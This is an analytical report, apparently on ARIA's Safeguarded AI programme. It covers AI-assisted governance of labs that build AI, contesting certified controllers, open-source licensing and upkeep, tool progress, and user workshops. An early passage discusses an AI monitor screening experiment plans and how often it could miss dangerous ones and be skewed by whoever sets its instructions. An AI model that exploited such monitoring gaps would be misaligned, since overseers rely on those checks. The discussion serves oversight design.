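Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, leads the programme's project on AI-enabled governance models for organisations that build advanced AI. In the call for the sociotechnical strand, ARIA asked for ways to keep risks and benefits to society a major factor in these organisations' decisions. It was most concerned about deployments, releases, publications, and experiments that might leak powerful malware.

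AI could make close supervision of research practical. Suppose a laboratory's bylaws require review of every experiment (an illustration, not one of the Centre's proposals). Researchers submit 2,000 plans a month, far more than a safety committee can read. An AI reads them all and sends 40 to the committee, which can block an experiment. The board can overrule the committee only if it publishes its reasons.

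If ten of the 2,000 plans are dangerous and the AI catches 90% of them, one dangerous plan a month still gets through on average. A random check of 100 unflagged plans would find it only about 5% of the time, so the committee would also need to test the AI with planted examples. Whoever chooses the AI and writes its instructions has a lot of influence over what the committee sees. The laboratory should therefore not have sole control of the AI, particularly if it is the laboratory's own model.

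Bylaws also need to be enforceable by someone outside the organisation, because a board that can quietly change a rule before a profitable release is not bound by it.

### Contesting a specification in force

A specification can affect people who had no part in writing it, and they may object for different reasons. A neighbour of the factory may claim that the controller broke its ten-second shutdown rule, which logs from a monitor could confirm. An engineer may claim that pressure rises faster than in the world model, and checking this would require new measurements. Residents may accept the logs and the model but want a stricter limit. That is a value judgement, and it should go back to whoever has authority to set the limit.

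Secrecy makes some of these challenges harder. Berrang and colleagues' method keeps the specification public, so residents can still argue about the limit, but someone injured by a hidden controller may be unable to find out why it acted as it did. The workshop report treats a record of an AI's reasoning as critical for contesting its decisions and deciding who is liable.

Ammann lists contestability among the questions the sociotechnical strand must answer, but does not name a body to hear complaints. Courts and safety regulators are the obvious candidates, since they already have procedures and powers. But their rulings could have an unusually wide effect, because changing one shared specification might change thousands of controllers at once. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a single judge reinterpreting the law for every law-following AI in the United States, and suggest having a randomly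 chosen panel of judges hear such cases first.

A successful challenge also requires new proofs. If the regulator cuts the shutdown deadline from ten seconds to five, the old certificate does not show that the controller meets the new deadline. Someone then has to decide whether the tank may keep running while the vendor works on a new proof. A simpler backup controller could take over if it already had a certificate for the stricter limit.

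### Licences and maintenance after 2027

A regulator has more reason to want an open checker if it cannot see the controller. Besides the MIT and Apache 2 licences and the patent pledge described earlier, ARIA requires a Creative Commons licence for non-software work, under which users need only credit the creator.

Users can choose either the MIT or the Apache 2 licence. The MIT licence allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays with the code. Apache 2 also grants explicit rights to the contributors' patents, and withdraws them from anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent. ARIA wants both because some other licences are compatible with only one of them. For example, programmers can combine software under version 2 of the GNU General Public License with MIT code but not with Apache 2 code.

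ARIA argues for openness because parties will not trust a checker they cannot inspect, and the same argument applies to the regulator. The regulator should inspect the code and build its own copy, because both licences let a vendor alter the checker and keep the changes secret. Openness only makes inspection possible, so somebody still has to pay experts to do it.

The programme closes at the end of 2027, and its licences let anyone continue the work but don't require anyone to. Ammann lists the upkeep of the open-source tools, including their documentation, standards and governance, as an unsolved problem. Revenue from commercial products might fund some of this work, since the applications strand allows proprietary components. But companies have more reason to maintain the parts they sell than a checker that everyone can use for free.

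A tank controller may run for twenty years. If a fault turns up in the checker in 2032, someone will have to repair it, work out which certificates relied on the faulty version, check them again and warn the factories. That takes a register of certificates and a permanent budget as well as volunteers.

A large quantum computer could break the binding property of the Pedersen commitments used in confidential proofs, but not their hiding property. The vendor's old secrets would stay safe, but the vendor could claim that an old commitment belonged to a different controller. The regulator would need new commitments based on stronger cryptography before that becomes possible.

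## What has been delivered and how usable it is

The amount of software to maintain after 2027 depends on what the backend and interface teams finish before then. If they started on time, they had used about 18 of their 27 or 30 months by early December 2026.

### The programme's own tests

In the 2025 call, ARIA planned to judge the backend against two sets of requirements. The theory teams would specify what an implementation of their languages had to do, and the machine-learning teams would specify how the backend should connect to their training loops. Funded teams from across the programme would review the interfaces for relevance, usefulness and performance.

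After 12 months, ARIA would also decide whether each project should continue, change direction or close. For this review, backend teams had to show that they could gather and define the requirements for the modelling language, and interface teams had to scope, design and test a small set of interfaces. A backend team could therefore pass with a good requirements document and no working software.

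The backend's test has become weaker since then. Cancelling the machine-learning strand removed one of the two sets of requirements. ARIA's *Funded projects* also marks seven of the theory teams' projects as closed, including one at Edinburgh on the programme's "core representation". A closed project may just have reached the end of its grant, but its team is less likely to be available to review the software. Ammann does not replace the lost requirements with measurable targets, such as the size of proof the backend should handle or how quickly it should check one.

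A different weakness of the interface test is that users inside the programme are not typical. Many are mathematicians or software engineers, they can ask the developers for help, and some helped decide which features to build. A supply-chain manager has none of these advantages. Good reviews would show only that the tools suit researchers, and a satisfied reviewer may still have misread a specification, as people familiar with formal methods often did in the comprehension experiments.

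The 12-month review was due around June 2026, but ARIA's programme page does not give the outcome. When the programme changed director, before the review was due, ARIA said the tooling teams' funding would continue. Ink & Switch and Topos both published new work on their tools between July and October, which is a mildly positive sign, though developers can keep working on open-source software after a grant ends.

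ARIA does not appear to publish the short progress reports that teams send it every quarter, so its silence is not evidence that any team failed. Missing software is better evidence that work is unfinished, because ARIA requires open licences for software and a team with a finished checker would have little reason to keep it private.

### Progress on the eleven aims

Ammann's May 2026 thesis lists five aims for the backend and six for the interfaces. In this table, "usable now" means that an outsider can use the software for real work, at least on a small scale. "Prototype" means that the software covers only part of the aim or comes with a warning from its developers. "Announced" means that no software for the aim appears to be public.

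| Strand | Aim | Status | Evidence and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backend | Structured objects | Usable now for models, but not for proofs | CatColab stores models as typed declarations (June 2026) |
| Backend | Branching and merging | Prototype | CatColab keeps a history of each notebook (June 2026). Coln rejects merges that break a rule, but was "heavily pre-alpha" (July 2026) |
| Backend | Proof-aware writes | Prototype | geolog checks axioms automatically (2026). Coln's link to Lean is still a plan |
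| Backend | Fast, parallel checking | Announced | No public checker or timings from the four funded teams (late 2026) |
| Backend | Local copies | Usable now for small groups | CatColab and GAIOS store documents in Automerge (2026). Access control is at an early stage |
| Interfaces | Authoring | Usable now | CatColab (June 2026), and Petrinaut's AI assistant, free in a browser (2026) |
| Interfaces | Elicitation | Prototype | Brunch, which HASH recommends for experimentation only (2026) |
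| Interfaces | Auditing | Prototype | CatColab displays the equations behind a model (March 2026), but does not search specifications for loopholes |
| Interfaces | Scalable oversight | Announced | No public tool for supervising many agents (late 2026) |
| Interfaces | Iteration | Prototype | Patterson's demonstrations of changing a database schema (October 2026), still under development |
| Interfaces | Run-time monitoring | Announced | No public monitor (late 2026) |

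The three aims that now have usable software all rely at least partly on work older than the backend and interface grants. Automerge already existed, Topos had launched CatColab eight months before the planned start, and HASH had built simulation software before Petrinaut. The grants have probably improved these tools, but they did not fund all the work behind them.

Three aims have no public software, and two of them, fast checking and scalable oversight, are the ones most closely tied to large groups of AI agents. Ammann made agents the backend's primary users only in May 2026, so the teams have had little time to respond. The delay still matters because the thesis depends on agents producing far more than people could check by hand, whereas small groups of people can manage with slower tools.

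### CatColab's releases

CatColab has the longest public record of any of these tools. Topos Institute announced it on 3 October 2024 as a demo under heavy development. It was meant to let people with no training in category theory, or even in mathematics, build models in languages based on category theory. Numbered releases followed, including three in the first half of 2026. Version 0.4 focused on analysing Petri nets. Version 0.5, released in March, focused on composing them, and version 0.6, released on 1 June, extended composition to stock-flow diagrams.

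Some smaller changes in version 0.6 affect daily use more. Topos Institute added a search box for finding a model to import into another, so users no longer have to copy and paste the model's web address. The developers also began publishing their design proposals. Each proposal records one person's plan on a particular date, with no promise of updates, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot use the proposals as a manual. Work has continued since June, including on the connection to Decapodes, and there may have been later releases.

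This pace shows that CatColab's developers are active and respond to problems they meet in their own modelling. Version 0.5, for instance, filled one of the gaps that Hosgood's virus model exposed. The release history does not show how many people use CatColab, or whether it meets its original aim of letting newcomers without mathematical training build correct models.

These releases also don't show when the programme will meet its hardest requirements. Most of the new features handle kinds of model that scientists already understand well. Proving a limit on the probability of harm in a system with a neural controller depends partly on mathematics that the theory teams are still developing, so more frequent releases would not necessarily make such a proof possible sooner.

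### The global-health workshop

The most detailed account of formal modelling in practice comes from a workshop on global health in January 2026. Hosgood organised it with Nina Fefferman and Mary Lou Zeeman, with support from the American Institute of Mathematics and a research centre on pandemics. *Why build a categorical model?* (Hosgood, 2026), a set of slides from a talk in March, works through the model of respiratory viruses described earlier, which Fefferman and Zeeman had helped to write. The exercise was to rebuild the model formally and explain it back to people who knew the subject, so that they could point out specific parts that sounded wrong.

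The published model has six equations with 16 terms in total. Hosgood's diagram has six quantities and 13 processes, because a process such as infection accounts for terms in several equations. Drawing the diagram brings out assumptions that are easy to miss in the equations. For example, the model assumes that interferon removes infected cells without being used up, which a reader of the equations would have to infer from the absence of a loss term in the interferon equation. The diagram shows this assumption with a dotted line, and an immunologist can judge whether it is realistic.

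The work was also laborious. Hosgood drew arrows between the wrong boxes or in the wrong direction, swapped the labels of parameters, and left out terms. One misspelling created a box called "inteferon" beside the one called "interferon". The final diagram still has a warning sign on the activation of B-cells and another on the growth of the healthy cells that the virus attacks. The second is there because this growth, which slows as the cells approach a maximum number, does not fit the notation.

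Hosgood drew these diagrams with Mermaid, a general-purpose tool that turns text into pictures and cannot check whether a model makes sense. CatColab removes the most frequent source of error by generating the equations itself. A type-checker can also reject references to undeclared quantities, which would catch some misspellings. But a diagram with two swapped parameters is still valid, so the modeller has to compare the generated equations with the originals.

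Hosgood concludes that building a formal model is useful but complex, and that the right tools make it considerably easier. The examples support this, but Hosgood helps to develop CatColab, and the slides include no timings or feedback from other participants. The workshop also had an unusual advantage: two of the model's original authors helped organise it and could explain what they had meant, whereas an epidemiologist working alone from the published paper would often have to guess.

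### Other users and reported failures

Most of the other evidence comes from the tools' makers. Ink & Switch, for example, uses Patchwork daily. ARIA reports that HASH is working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools for drug supply chains, but gives no results. The teams' release notes and project pages contain no user study of CatColab, Petrinaut, Brunch or GAIOS, and no example of an outside organisation relying on one of them for an important decision.

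Most reports of failures also come from the developers. They have since fixed a bug that could leave CatColab documents permanently unreadable, begun replacing Patchwork's synchronisation server, which sometimes timed out under heavy load, and completed a working connection between CatColab and Decapodes after an attempt in 2024 stalled. These problems are ordinary in young software and do not show that the approach is wrong. The lack of complaints from outsiders is not very reassuring, though, because there may be very few outside users.

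### Two workshops at MongoDB

Better evidence on whether AI helps people start formal modelling comes from the database company MongoDB. Its engineers used TLA+, the language that Specula's agents write their models in, rather than the programme's own tools.

In *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* (2026), the organiser Murat Demirbas compares two workshops held two years apart. The first lasted two days, with a day and a half of instruction. People liked learning about TLA+, but only one or two took up modelling. The second, on 11 May 2026, had less than two hours of instruction. Participants then chose a current work project and began modelling it, while Claude Code handled the syntax and the organisers helped anyone who got stuck.

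Almost everyone at the second workshop started a model, almost all of them of part of a real project. Several found ambiguities in their designs or ways a system might stop making progress. One participant had tried to write TLA+ before language models were available and called it "prohibitively difficult". When the organisers asked how likely people were to use TLA+ in future, most answered 4 or 5 out of 5.

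Besides using AI, the second workshop was much shorter and moved to practical work sooner, and its participants may have been keener from the start. Demirbas gives no attendance figures, and the survey was taken too soon after the workshop to measure how many people were still modelling months later. Even so, going from one or two people to nearly everyone is a large change, and several participants said Claude had removed syntax as a barrier.

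Demirbas does not report comparing the models with the running systems, so it is unclear whether they were right. The SysMoBench results showed that AI often writes valid TLA+ models that behave differently from the real software. The organisers do not expect AI to remove this difficulty. *Thinking in TLA+* (Demirbas, 2026) argues that syntax is no longer the bottleneck but that engineers still need judgement about what to model. *Intro to TLA+ for the LLM Era*, by a co-organiser, says engineers remain responsible for understanding their system and defining what counts as correct.

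The workshop also produced a short guide for AI assistants that could be useful to the programme. Before writing anything, the assistant should ask the user for design documents and source code, and find out which property matters. It should start with the most abstract model possible, explain each action in a comment, and aim for 50 to 200 lines, which an engineer can read in one sitting.

MongoDB's engineers already knew how to program and understood the systems they were modelling. A logistics manager would have more to learn, even with the same assistant. The engineers' most common suggestions were ways to make modelling a normal part of design work, such as appointing people in the company to promote it. Better software alone may therefore not be enough to get people to use the programme's tools.

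### Which tools the cybersecurity projects use

By November 2026 ARIA had announced eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million of funding. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. These teams would be demanding users of the programme's toolkit, so their choice of tools would be a good test of how useful it is. ARIA did not specify in its announcement which tools they chose.

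ARIA's guidance to applicants suggests that most will use existing proof tools. Its May 2026 call cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications in three established systems as evidence that AI can now write verified software. Language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which works with the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean. ARIA also expects the teams to use several different sets of proof tools. The call's main text does not require teams to use the programme's toolkit, and it rules out projects that would only build tools. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* advises teams to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on".

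The schedule supports the same conclusion. The first projects were due to start on 1 September and run in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for a team to build and verify a component, one week for a separate "red team" to attack it, and one week for review. A team with six weeks to produce its first verified component needs tools that work from the first day. Lean, unlike Coln, already had a large library and many users. Choosing Lean in September would show that the programme's backend was not ready, but not that its design was wrong. A team that chose Lean might also be able to adopt Coln later through Coln's planned link to Lean.

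The choice matters because Ammann's definition of success for the programme includes both applications that demonstrate AI-enabled formal methods on important systems and a toolkit that makes those demonstrations possible. If all eight projects succeed with existing tools, the programme will have its demonstrations but little evidence about the toolkit.

AI is already verifying software on a large scale outside the programme. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. By comparison, verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. Results like Anthropic's weaken the case for waiting for a new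 backend before verifying ordinary software. They matter less for power grids or epidemics, where a proof also needs a good model of the physical world and often has to handle probabilities.

ARIA requires the eight project teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders should eventually be able to see which tools they used. If the first cycle started on time, it ended in late October 2026, but no results from it appear to be public. The projects run until the end of November 2027. ARIA still accepts applications and reviews them every quarter, so a later team could choose the programme's toolkit if it matures in time.
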